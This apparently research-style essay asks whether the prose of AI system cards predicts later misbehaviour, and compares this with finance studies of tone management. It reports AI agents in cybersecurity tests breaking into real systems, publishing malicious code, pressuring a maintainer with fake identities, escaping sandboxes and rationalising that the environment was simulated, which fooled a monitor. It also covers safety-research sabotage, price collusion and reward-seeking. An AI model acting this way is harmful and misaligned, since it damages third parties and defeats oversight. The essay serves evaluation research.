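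As in the finance studies, a language model's training data may also cover what happened after a report came out. If the language model recognises the GPT-4o update, it may rate a vague remark about the model's tone as serious because its training data described the sycophancy that followed. Replacing the names of models, companies and tests with neutral labels makes this less likely. To check whether the labels work, the researcher can ask the language model to identify the model in each passage. With 28 equally likely candidates, random guesses would be right less than 4% of the time, so a much higher success rate means that the labels haven't hidden the model's identity. They will probably fail for famous episodes, which are recognisable from the events alone. For those, the researcher can use a language model trained only on earlier text, as in the finance studies. Human coders remember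 the news as well, so at least one of them should be someone who hasn't followed it.

### A worked example from the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, includes a six-sentence paragraph on safeguards and harmlessness. It starts at the bottom of page 2 and describes the results of standard tests, mostly by comparison with Opus 5. Under the rules above, the paragraph contains ten findings.

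| Finding | Compared with Opus 5 | Severity of the subject (0–4) | Stated frequency | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance on the standard tests | "Broadly comparable" | Mixed | None | None |
| Refusal of harmless requests | No comparison | 1 | "Rarely" | None |
| Harmless responses to single messages, with the drop mainly on illegal substances | Slightly worse | 3 | None | None |
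| Longer conversations about biological weapons | Better | 4 | None | None |
| Longer conversations about tracking and surveillance | Worse | 3 | None | None |
| Longer conversations about influence operations | Worse | 3 | None | None |
| Child safety | Comparable | 3 | None | None |
| Mental health | Comparable | 3 | None | None |
| Election integrity | Slightly worse | 3 | None | "Within the margin of error" |
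| Even-handedness on political prompts | Slightly better | 2 | None | None |

Every row has the same place (the executive summary) and the same author (Anthropic). The first three findings are on page 2 and the rest are on page 3. All ten are new to a reader who has seen only the "low" rating for alignment risk and the launch post's opening claims about the behavioural audit and prompt injection. The answer could be very different if the findings were compared with every number in the card. The coder would then look up each test in the body of the card and mark the finding as a repeat if the test's result is there. The detail about illegal substances would still count as new if the tables gave only an overall rate.

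Six of the ten findings have a severity of 3 because the paragraph lists subjects but doesn't describe what the model wrote. For illegal substances, a second coder could reasonably choose 2, since the summary doesn't specify whether the requests were about making drugs or about safe doses. That coder might also treat the subject of the drop as a separate finding, for a total of 11. Disagreements like these are the reason to measure coders' agreement on how to split the text into findings, as well as on the codes.

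The paragraph also shows the weaknesses of the automatic tools. Anthropic reports the improvement on biological weapons and both clear setbacks in one sentence, so a classifier that gives each sentence a single label will miss at least one of them. A word list that scores "weapons" as negative would count the clearest improvement in the paragraph as a setback, and one that scores "harmless" as positive would count a decline in harmless responses as an improvement.

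Masking digits would change almost nothing, because the only numbers are in the models' names. The results are in phrases like "slightly lower" and "comparable", which would also have to be masked. Replacing "Claude Opus 5.5" with "the new model" and "Claude Opus 5" with "the earlier model" removes the obvious clues to the models' identities. For the rewording test, the researcher could replace "regressed" with "did less well" and check that the severity and direction stay the same.

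After coding a whole report this way, the researcher can reduce it to a few measures chosen in advance. One is the number of findings at severity 3 or above that got worse and that no headline score covers. This paragraph contributes four, or three without the election result that fell within the margin of error. Longer reports tend to have higher totals because they contain more findings, so the researcher also has to account for length. Among the OpenAI cards that Khuu and colleagues list, GPT-5.1's has five pages and GPT-5's has about 60.

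## Testing whether the text foretells later trouble

After coding a report's text, a researcher chooses an outcome to test it against. Ideally, people who had no part in the report determine whether the outcome occurred, and they check for it the same way for every model.

### Choosing an outcome

| Outcome | Who establishes it | Independence from the card's author | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
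| Incident | Whoever finds and discloses it | From none to complete | Depends on how people use the model and how hard they look |
| Later result from an outside evaluator | The evaluator | High, if the developer can't edit it | Depends on the developer for access |
| Behaviour on a test built after the card | Whoever builds the test | High for outsiders, low for the developer | The builder may copy a failure already known |
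| Withdrawn or patched release | The developer | Low | Makes a developer that acts quickly look worse |
| Revised risk level | The developer | None | Usually covers all of a company's models at once |

Entries in public incident databases can come from the developers' own reports, so they are not always independent evidence. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the risks Anthropic discussed in its August risk report as a "hazard", because harm was plausible but had not happened. A researcher who counted this entry as an outcome would be testing Anthropic's text against information that also came from Anthropic.

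The number of incidents also depends on what counts as a single incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers a cybersecurity test in Britain in July 2026 as one incident, although the test involved 19 separate actions by two companies' models.

An outcome also has to vary between models for the text to predict differences in it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. Because all four models had the same result, it can't be used to test whether the text predicts which models will cause trouble.

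The developer's own revised risk level is the weakest outcome to test against. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes its increase in risk level from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 to the incidents in cybersecurity tests, so a study that used both the incidents and the new risk level as outcomes would count the same events twice. Risk levels can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's behavior. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier.

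The change is easy to misdate. In the June summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic mistakenly called the risk "low". It had called the risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" in the body of the card, and it corrected the summary on 25 June. A researcher who coded only the first version of the summary would see no change in August.

### An early experiment with written summaries

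*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a written summary of a language model distinguishes it from other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, itself a language model, read another model's answers on a topic in small batches and wrote a summary of its strengths and weaknesses, revising it after each batch. A second language model then received the summaries of two models, along with both models' answers to three new questions, and had to match each set of answers to its model. Guessing would be right half the time. The experiment covered nine models, with 8,640 trials per topic.

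For comparison, a scores-only method matched the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score. Another method replaced each summary with a few of the model's earlier answers. The table gives the share of correct matches for five of the topics.

| Topic | Scores only | Written summary | Example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| High school physics | 70% | 73% | 59% |
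| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Agreeing to become less helpful, harmless and honest | 56% | 74% | 90% |
| Short-sighted pursuit of reward | 60% | 80% | 95% |

The summaries beat the scores by at most three points on school and college subjects, but by 18 and 20 points on the two AI-risk topics. Perhaps a score captures most of what matters about a model's mathematical ability, while models with similar scores on a risk test can still behave in recognisably different ways.

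The example answers did even better on the risk topics, partly because some models use stock phrases that identify them. When Yang and colleagues removed the models' reasoning and kept only the final choices, the summaries did best, which suggests that they described what the models did, not just how they sounded. Summaries inevitably lose some of what the examples contain, which is a reason to publish transcripts alongside them.

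The experiment comes close to testing whether the text adds information to the scores, but the guessing model saw only one or the other, never both. If the summary beats the best possible use of the scores, it must contain something they lack, but a better use of the scores might have narrowed the gap. The model was also predicting only more answers to the same kind of question. The summaries came from a model with no commercial interest in the results, whereas developers write the system cards for their own products.

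Later studies of real documentation, such as those by Khuu and colleagues and by Mamirov and colleagues, have mostly examined what the documentation covers. Neither these studies nor *Report Cards* tested whether the text of a system card predicts later trouble once the scores are known.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests as simulations and told the models that they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, involving six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. It later found a fourth, from January. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

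The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a similar case with different causes. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and having the developers' safety filters switched off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, it used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

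Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten runs, out of 43 (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 could be from about 10% to 36%, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were.

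Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents partly to two traits. One is motivated reasoning, which here meant explaining away signs that the internet was real. The other is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both traits in earlier system cards, so the incidents are a rough retrospective test of that text. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic called the traits "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

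| Card | What the text described | Where | Score for the same trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Reckless steps in pursuit of a task, mostly by early versions | Page 10 and from page 54 | No separate score in the headline results; overall misaligned behaviour about 1.4 out of 10, the best so far |
| Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Reckless or destructive acts in pursuit of a user's goal | Summary (page 4), key findings (page 99), details (pages 132–134) | 1–2% of sessions flagged; worse than Opus 4.8 |
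| Mythos 5 | Reading instructions as granting more permission than they did | Page 104 | Less than 0.01% of monitored completions |
| Mythos 5 | Arguing around a rule on narrow semantic grounds | Page 107, last of eight observations from training | None |
| Mythos 5 | Excusing price-fixing in a simulated business | Page 132 | None for the excuse; rate of collusion more than double that of Opus 4.8 |

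Anthropic's statement is accurate, but one of the two traits was harder to find. The June summary reported that Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly and, judging by its internal activity, is aware when it oversteps. Rationalising appeared only in the body.

The closest match to the later events is on page 132. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated shops, reported that Fable 5 rationalised its misbehaviour more than any other model it had tested. The model often reasoned that nobody real could be hurt, as when it considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In the software-library incident, Mythos 5, the same underlying model, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. A reader in June could have recognised this habit, but could hardly have known that the model would repeat it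 on the real internet.

The text also gave little idea of how serious the behaviour could become. Anthropic says the incidents were worse than anything in its earlier cards and that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Timing weakens the test further. According to Anthropic, all four incidents happened in evaluations that it regularly runs before releasing a model. The January incident preceded the system card for Opus 4.6, and the Mythos 5 incident probably preceded the June card. Text published after an incident may foretell its discovery, but not the incident itself. The UK test is a clearer case because the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, more than six weeks after the card came out.

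The institute had contributed a warning to that card that sabotage of safety research had increased sevenfold, from 2% of cases for Mythos Preview to 14% for Mythos 5. In those cases, the models were only continuing sabotage whose first steps the testers had written. The institute called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it implied for real use.

Another remark in the June card looks more significant now. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the alignment chapter and printed the review on pages 102 and 103. The review included the comment that staff had expected some of the setbacks as a result of decisions to improve other aspects of the model, and that the chapter did not explain those decisions. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises in respecting boundaries, largely because employees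 found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. The comment may refer to this decision, though Anthropic doesn't confirm this.

### Whether the text did better than the scores

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the situation in which a model could complete its task only by going outside the permitted systems. It ran eight models through the simulation and recorded how often each did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. The outcome is therefore measured the same way for every model.

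| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (separate test) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The risk labels did not help predict these results. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 were both rated "very low" in June, but Mythos 5 had the highest rate of severe harm and Sonnet 5 had the lowest. The main behavioural audit did little better, since it found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, which had less than half Mythos 5's rate.

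Someone who had read pages 132 to 134 of the June card would have made a better forecast. Anthropic reported there that Mythos 5 took destructive actions more often than Opus 4.8, that these actions tended to have a larger impact, and that it bypassed safety guardrails more often. Much of this passage, however, consists of numerical results, so it adds information beyond the headline scores but much less beyond the card's full set of numbers.

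Rationalising is a better test of the prose, because Anthropic had not been tracking it closely or measuring it across training runs before the incidents. In a later test with 12 scenarios, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 out of 10 for biased reasoning, slightly better than Opus 4.8 at around 4.6, which doesn't fit Andon Labs' description of a model that rationalised more than any other. However, Anthropic found Mythos 5 unusual during training in its use of one specific excuse, that a situation was only simulated, so the precise description held up better than the general one.

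None of this is independent evidence. Anthropic designed the tests after studying what Mythos 5 had done in its incident and used similar scenarios, which may have made that model look worse than the others. The models were also right when they concluded that the tests were simulations.

Researchers should take the outcomes from the data, not from the developer's description of them. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every replication, but in Anthropic's own chart, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5. In a third test, based on the attack on Hugging Face, none of the production models carried out the attack, so Mythos 5 did no worse than the others.

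### Warnings that nothing followed

Of the 13 key findings in the alignment chapter for Mythos 5, nine raise some concern. Besides recklessness, they cover helping with misuse, inventing missing information, reporting users' wrongdoing without being asked, continuing bad behaviour that someone else started, trying to satisfy a grader, recognising tests, hiding awareness of wrongdoing, and reasoning in ways that people find hard to follow. Recklessness clearly matches the incidents, and recognising tests arguably does. The incident reports are not about the other seven.

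One match between a card and a later incident proves little about the writer's foresight, because a match is likely even by chance. Suppose there are 15 possible kinds of concern, a card mentions nine of them at random, and any incident could reasonably fit three of the 15. The chance that the card mentions at least one of those three is about 96%.

Hindsight also makes matching easier. Anthropic studied the incidents, named the two traits, and then pointed to earlier passages that fitted them. "Recklessness" is broad enough to fit most incidents in which an agent does damage to finish a task. In a fairer test, people who don't know what happened would read the June card and predict the three most likely kinds of trouble. Others who haven't read the card would describe the incidents, and a third group would judge whether the predictions matched the descriptions.

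Comparing models produces more apparent false alarms. hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the April card, quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes a further caution that reckless and deceptive behaviour did "not appear to be completely absent" from the final version. Yet Mythos Preview was not involved in any of the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, while Opus 4.7 was involved in at least one.

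Similarly, in June Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as higher than that of previous Sonnet models. In the replication test, Sonnet 5 took severely harmful actions in 12% of runs, compared with 27% for its predecessor. The warning could still be right if it was about greater damage rather than more frequent misbehaviour. A researcher has to decide in advance which of these a risk warning predicts, or every result will seem to confirm it.

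In the June card, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as similar in recklessness to other recent Claude models. A test that recorded only whether a card mentions recklessness would therefore put most of these models in the same group, so the test also has to use the comparisons with earlier models.

Some incidents can't test whether a card's text predicts trouble, because no card was published before they happened. One of Anthropic's four incidents, for example, involved an unreleased internal research model. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents belongs in the data only if OpenAI had published a card for the specific models the agents ran on before the attack.

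### Exposure and the effort of looking

The number of known incidents depends on how a model behaves, how many chances it has to do harm, and how likely anyone is to notice. A study that counts only the incidents cannot separate these three factors.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs at the UK institute, while Anthropic's first review found incidents in 0.004% of runs. The first rate is about 5,000 times the second, but this is weak evidence about the models because the tests were so different. Anthropic's review covered many models and tests, while the institute ran one hard challenge with open internet access and no safety filters. In some of the institute's runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The institute notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned action in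 some runs where they had what they needed.

Safeguards can also prevent a warning from coming true. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. A correct warning about the underlying model might therefore be followed by trouble with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5. The researcher should compare rates among runs with similar access and safeguards, or use a test that gives every model the same opportunities.

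People also find more incidents when they look harder. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its first search missed some transcripts, and it found the January incident only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The UK institute also reviewed its records, and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

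Text can seem to predict trouble when it doesn't, because companies differ in how hard they search for incidents. A frank company may write more warnings, search harder for incidents, and disclose more of them. Across companies, models whose cards contain more warnings would then have more known incidents, even if the warnings contained no information about which models were dangerous.

The opposite error is also possible, because one of these traits, rationalising, makes misconduct harder to detect. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A model whose card correctly describes it as prone to rationalising may therefore have fewer known incidents, because its rationalisations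 hide some of them.

### How many cards a test would need

Suppose a researcher has one measure of the text, chosen in advance, and wants to know whether it predicts an outcome after controlling for two things, such as the headline score and the length of the report. The relevant figure is the partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the text and the outcome move together once the controls have explained what they can. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, it must be at least about:

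r = tanh(2.80 / √(n − k − 3))

Here n is the number of cards and k is the number of controls. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The function tanh converts the result back to the scale of a correlation. With 28 cards and two controls, the square root is 4.80, the fraction is 0.58, and r is about 0.53. With 100 cards and the same two controls, r is about 0.28.

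A partial correlation of 0.53 is high. The hypothetical warning that separated a 25% risk of an incident from a 5% risk would be very useful to a buyer or regulator, but its correlation with incidents is only 0.28. A study of 100 cards would be just large enough to detect it. With 28 cards, the chance of detecting it would be about 28%, so finding no effect would be very weak evidence that there is none.

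A positive result from 28 cards would also mislead. With so few cards, an estimate has to exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so if the true value were 0.28, every significant positive estimate would be too high by more than a third. These figures are approximate for yes-or-no outcomes, and the problem is probably worse for rare incidents. If 10% of models have an incident, only about three of the 28 cards would describe a model that had one.

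The formula also assumes that the cards are independent, but cards from one developer share authors, templates, tests, lawyers and disclosure habits. Their outcomes are also linked. One partner's mistake led to all four of Anthropic's incidents, one search uncovered the first three, and one decision in August changed the risk rating for the company's models together. Seven Anthropic cards therefore provide less evidence about whether text predicts trouble than seven independent cards would.

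If each of n cards shares its developer with m − 1 others, and ρ is the correlation between cards from the same developer, a standard correction gives the effective number of cards as roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). A typical card in Free Systems' collection shares its developer with four or five others. If ρ were 0.3, the 28 cards would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and the smallest detectable correlation would rise to nearly 0.8. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for this purpose, and the reduction in effective number is smaller for a measure that varies a lot within each company. But adding more cards from OpenAI and Anthropic would clearly help less than adding the same number from companies not yet in the data.

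### Comparing findings within one report

A researcher can avoid much of this problem by comparing findings from the same report. The researcher pairs two findings with similar scores and severity, one with a written warning and one without. Testers then run new tests on both behaviours, and the researcher counts how often the trouble turns up in the behaviour with the warning. Both findings have the same developer, model, date and house style, so none of these can explain a difference.

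Only pairs in which exactly one finding leads to trouble are informative. If that finding is the one with the warning in three-quarters of these pairs, about 30 informative pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the pattern. If one pair in ten is informative, the researcher needs about 300 pairs, or 600 findings. A handful of long system cards could supply that many if coders can find good matches. The pairs should come from several models and companies, because a single bad trait can affect many findings about one model.

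The testers must not know which findings came with a warning, because they would probably look harder at those. They also need access to the version of the model that the card describes, since the developer may have fixed a problem after writing about it. The method can't show whether a report's overall tone predicts later trouble, because both findings in a pair come from the same report, so testing that would still require comparing whole reports.

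## How companies manage tone and how researchers detect it

Public companies write their own earnings press releases, and few rules govern the prose. An upbeat release may reflect a good year. Managers may know of good news that isn't in the accounts yet, or they may want to distract investors from bad news. Counting the positive and negative words in a release doesn't show which of these explains its tone.

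To tell these cases apart, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, estimated how upbeat each release should have been given the company's results, then checked what happened to the companies whose releases were more upbeat than that. (This Huang is not the Huang of the analyst-report study.)

### Estimating abnormal tone

Their sample was 14,475 annual earnings releases by US companies from 1997 to 2007. They counted the positive and negative words in each, using a list that Loughran and McDonald had compiled for financial text:

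Tone = (positive words − negative words) / all words

A positive word directly after "no" or "not" counts as negative. The average tone was 0.43%, or about four more positive words than negative ones per 1,000 words.

For each year, they then estimated this regression:

Tone = α + β₁·Earnings + β₂·EarningsChange + β₃·Loss + β₄·ForecastSurprise + β₅·NextYearForecast + β₆·ShareReturn + β₇·BookToMarket + β₈·Size + β₉·Age + β₁₀·ReturnVolatility + β₁₁·EarningsVolatility + β₁₂·BusinessSegments + β₁₃·GeographicSegments + ε

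The first five terms describe the company's profits and analysts' forecasts. The next two reflect investors' expectations, and the rest cover the company's size, age, risk and complexity. The tone the regression predicts is the normal tone, and the residual, ε, is the abnormal tone.

Suppose a 1,000-word release has 22 positive words and 10 negative ones, so its tone is 1.2%. If the regression predicts 0.5% for a company with these results, the abnormal tone is 0.7%, or seven more net positive words than expected. That is about one standard deviation.

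The regression explains only 4.4% of the variation in tone, so the other 95.6% counts as abnormal, including whatever is due to chance or to the habits of whoever drafted the release. A lasting house style probably accounts for little of this, because a company's abnormal tone in one year was almost unrelated to its abnormal tone the next. Random noise would also tend to hide links between abnormal tone and later events rather than create them.

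### What followed unusually upbeat releases

Huang and colleagues found that abnormally upbeat releases preceded worse results, the opposite of what we would expect if managers used abnormal tone to pass on good news early. Among companies with similar current earnings, each additional standard deviation of abnormal tone was associated with earnings that were lower by 0.20% of assets after one year and 0.41% after three. The three-year shortfall is about a ninth of the median company's earnings, which were 3.79% of assets. Cash flow was also lower, by 0.24% of assets after one year and 0.39% after three. These estimates control for unusual accounting adjustments, which companies can also use to make a year look better.

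Investors at first took the upbeat wording as good news. In the three days around the announcement, the tenth of companies with the highest abnormal tone had returns about 0.6 percentage points above those of the lowest tenth, other things being equal. They then fell behind by 2.1 points over the next 60 trading days and 3.8 points over 120. The 120-day shortfall was more than six times the early gain, so investors did more than correct their first reaction and probably also learned of problems they hadn't seen in the release.

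The link between tone and later performance depends on how researchers measure tone. With another finance word list, abnormal tone no longer significantly predicted earnings or cash flow at any horizon, although the estimates pointed in the same direction. When managers' own earnings forecasts were added to the regression, only one of the six performance results remained significant. Adding the forecasts also removed about three-quarters of the sample, which may explain the loss of significance in that check but not in the one with the other word list.

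### When companies wrote this way

Managers sometimes have reason to want a high share price, for example before selling new shares. Before a grant of stock options, they have reason to want a low one, because the options usually let them buy shares later at the grant-day price. The table shows how the odds of several events changed when abnormal tone was one standard deviation higher.

| Event | Tone that would help managers | Change in the odds |
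|---|---|---|
| Profit just matches or beats last year's | Upbeat | +9% |
| Profit just matches or beats analysts' forecast | Upbeat | +7% |
| Company corrects misreported earnings within two years | Upbeat | +11% |
| Company issues many new shares within a year | Upbeat | +9% |
| Company makes a large acquisition within a year | Upbeat | +10% |
| Chief executive receives a large option grant that year | Gloomy | −8% |

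The option result is the strongest evidence that executives manage tone deliberately, because an executive who sincerely overrates the company would have no reason to turn gloomy in years with a large option grant. That executive might still write upbeat releases and later disappoint investors. But Huang and colleagues didn't have the grant dates, so they couldn't check that the gloomy wording came first.

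All of these effects are small. About 10% of the companies issued many new shares in the following year, and a 9% increase in the odds raises that to just under 11%. Abnormal tone is therefore informative about companies on average, but it is nearly useless for identifying which company is about to sell shares.

### British companies that used tone to inform

Other researchers, including Demers and Vega in *Soft Information in Earnings Announcements*, have found that upbeat wording in quarterly releases precedes good results. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings differ from Demers and Vega's. They attribute the difference partly to their use of abnormal tone, since total tone also reflects how well the company is doing.

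That explanation doesn't work for *Discretionary Tone, Annual Earnings and Market Returns* (Rahman, 2019), which used nearly the same regression on British companies and got a different answer. From 2007 to 2014, companies listed in the UK had to publish a short update, called an interim management statement, in the first and third quarters of each year, and they could largely choose what to put in it. Rahman read 1,032 of these statements from 100 companies and classified every clause as positive, negative or neutral.

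Companies with a more positive abnormal tone in the third quarter went on to report higher earnings for the year, but there was no such link in the first quarter. Most of the third-quarter link came from companies that wrote more negative clauses than their circumstances predicted and had lower earnings. Share prices moved in the direction of the tone and did not reverse over the next 60 trading days.

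In an earlier draft, *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements* (2017), Rahman also looked at cash flow. Unusually negative third-quarter wording was again the more reliable signal, predicting both lower earnings and lower cash flow for the year, while unusually positive wording predicted only higher earnings.

Rahman suggests that managers are more careful late in the year because investors will soon see the annual results and can catch a false claim. Managers also know more by then.

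Two differences between the studies help reconcile the American and British results. Rahman used third-quarter statements to predict the results of a year that was mostly over, while Huang and colleagues used annual releases to predict the following three years. The British statements also contained fewer numbers. Rahman cites a count of 240 statements in which fewer than half reported past earnings, and only about a third of that information was numerical. When a company describes its profits only in words, a regression on published figures will classify some ordinary news as abnormal tone.

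### Three tests for telling the two apart

A residual can contain honest private knowledge, an attempt to mislead, sincere misjudgement and noise. Researchers can't separate these using the text alone, so they also consider later events and the writer's situation.

| Test | If the tone informs | If the tone misleads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later performance | Upbeat wording precedes better results | It precedes worse results | Sincere over-optimism looks the same as deception |
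| Later share price | The first reaction lasts | The first reaction reverses | Shows that readers were wrong, not that anyone meant them to be |
| Incentives at the time | Tone doesn't follow the writer's interests | Tone rises and falls with them | The events may have other causes |

Only the third test bears directly on intent, and it is the least conclusive on its own. For example, good prospects might lead a company both to issue shares and to sound upbeat. The American case is fairly persuasive because all three tests support the same conclusion.

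The two studies disagree about how to interpret abnormal tone that predicts nothing. Huang and colleagues count it as consistent with misleading investors, since it doesn't inform them, while Rahman calls it noise. Rahman's reading seems better, because tone that predicts nothing is weak evidence that anyone was trying to deceive. On Rahman's reading, the American performance result changes from "misleads" to "noise" when the word list changes.

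### Different messages on the same day

A company's tone can also differ between its earnings release and its conference call. Executives usually hold the call within a few hours of the release to present the results and answer analysts' questions. *Mixed Messages* (Tabatabaei, 2025) compared the two for 29,583 quarterly announcements by large US companies in the S&P 500 index between 2006 and 2023. It classified a release or call as positive if it had more positive than negative words, and an announcement as inconsistent if the two were classified differently.

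Amazon's earnings release for the second quarter of 2013 was full of new products and partnerships. Executives left these out of their presentation on the earnings call and sounded more negative, though the financial figures were the same. Amazon's share price rose at first, then drifted down over the following quarter. Insiders sold an unusually large number of shares in the week after the announcement.

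Tabatabaei found the same pattern across the sample. After inconsistent announcements, share prices drifted down for about two months, insiders sold more than usual, and profitability and revenue growth later weakened. Trading volume was lower and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, which suggests that investors were unsure how to interpret the news and waited. A manager with bad news could benefit from this uncertainty, because readers put less weight on a signal they find unclear.

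It is less certain that companies do this on purpose. More than 17,000 of the announcements, well over half, were inconsistent, and in all but 954 of these the release was negative and the presentation positive. A difference this common may reflect how people write and speak more than strategy. The results were particularly strong in the other 954 cases, like Amazon's, where the release was positive and the presentation negative, and these are harder to dismiss as a difference in format.

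To rule out chance, Tabatabaei had a language model write a press release from each call. These releases matched the tone of the calls much better than the real ones did. But the model worked only from the call, so it would naturally reproduce the call's tone. The test shows that real releases are not summaries of calls, but it doesn't show that managers planned the difference in tone. Inconsistency was also more common when a company was doing badly, and a company with mixed news may produce inconsistent text without planning to.

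An absolute tone score based on word counts means little outside the study that produced it. Only 36% of Tabatabaei's releases were positive, compared with roughly three-quarters of those that Huang and colleagues collected. Both studies used Loughran and McDonald's word lists, but they covered different companies and years and cleaned the text differently.

Companies can also influence readers by moving good news to the top without changing the wording. *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases* compares the first part of each release with the whole and finds that the opening is more positive on average. The American Accounting Association describes research in which companies put temporarily good figures in their headlines and investors overreacted to them. A word count for the whole document would not detect either practice.

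### Writing for software

Investors increasingly use software to read company reports, and companies know this. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that algorithms might count against the firm. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes his example and tests whether other companies do something similar.

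Their test relies on the publication of a new word list in 2011. Researchers had long measured negative tone with a general-purpose list from Harvard. Loughran and McDonald (2011) showed in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* that almost three-quarters of the words this list identified as negative in company reports are not usually negative in finance, and they published a replacement. The new list soon became standard in both research and investors' software. If companies write for that software, they should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not those on the old one.

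Cao and colleagues estimated how often software reads each company's filings by counting machine downloads, meaning those from internet addresses that fetch documents in bulk. They compared companies with many and few machine downloads, before and after the new list came out. Until 2011, the two groups' use of words on the new list, relative to words on the Harvard list, moved in parallel. Afterwards, companies with more machine downloads cut their use of the new list's negative words by more than the others did. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a further drop of about one word per 1,000, from an average of around 20.

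Companies did not use fewer words from the Harvard list as machine readership rose, and may have used slightly more. It is therefore unlikely that they simply had less bad news, which should have reduced their use of words from both lists. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers replaced words on the new list with synonyms from the Harvard list. A writer could also avoid both lists, for instance by changing "we lost two large customers" to "two large customers did not renew".

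The list had been online in a working paper since 2009, which makes the timing less exact. But few people cited it before 2011, and companies that reacted early would have blurred the break rather than created it.

A similar change followed the 2018 release of the language model BERT. Lv used BERT to measure tone and found that negative tone fell more at companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI. It fell even though BERT uses context, which makes swapping single words less likely to distort its results. Voice-analysis software also rated managers on conference calls as more positive and excited at companies with more machine readers.

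Some of the adaptation is harmless. Companies with more machine readers also produced filings whose tables and numbers were easier for software to extract, which helps anyone who analyses them.

Cao and colleagues found that companies about to raise money removed negative words to a greater extent, while those at greater risk of lawsuits did so to a lesser extent. But the law can discourage plain speech as well as spin. Badawi and Baker (2026) found in *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law* that companies that made the risk sections of their annual reports more factual had higher share returns in the following weeks, but were also more likely to be sued.

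### Why a published measure can stop working

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, a general problem that economists call Goodhart's law. How much less reliable it becomes depends on who is influencing it.

Suppose a tone score is the sum of a company's true condition and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The true condition then explains half of the variation in scores. If every company makes its text more upbeat by the same amount, the ranking and the share explained stay the same. If companies do so by different amounts, unrelated to their condition and with a variance of 1, the share explained falls to a third.

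Tone management does the most damage when companies in trouble use it most. If each company uses its wording to hide half of the difference between its condition and the average, the variance due to true condition falls from 1 to 0.25, and its share of the score's total variance falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If companies hide all of the difference, the score contains no information about their condition. If they overcompensate, upbeat text becomes a bad sign, as it was in the American releases.

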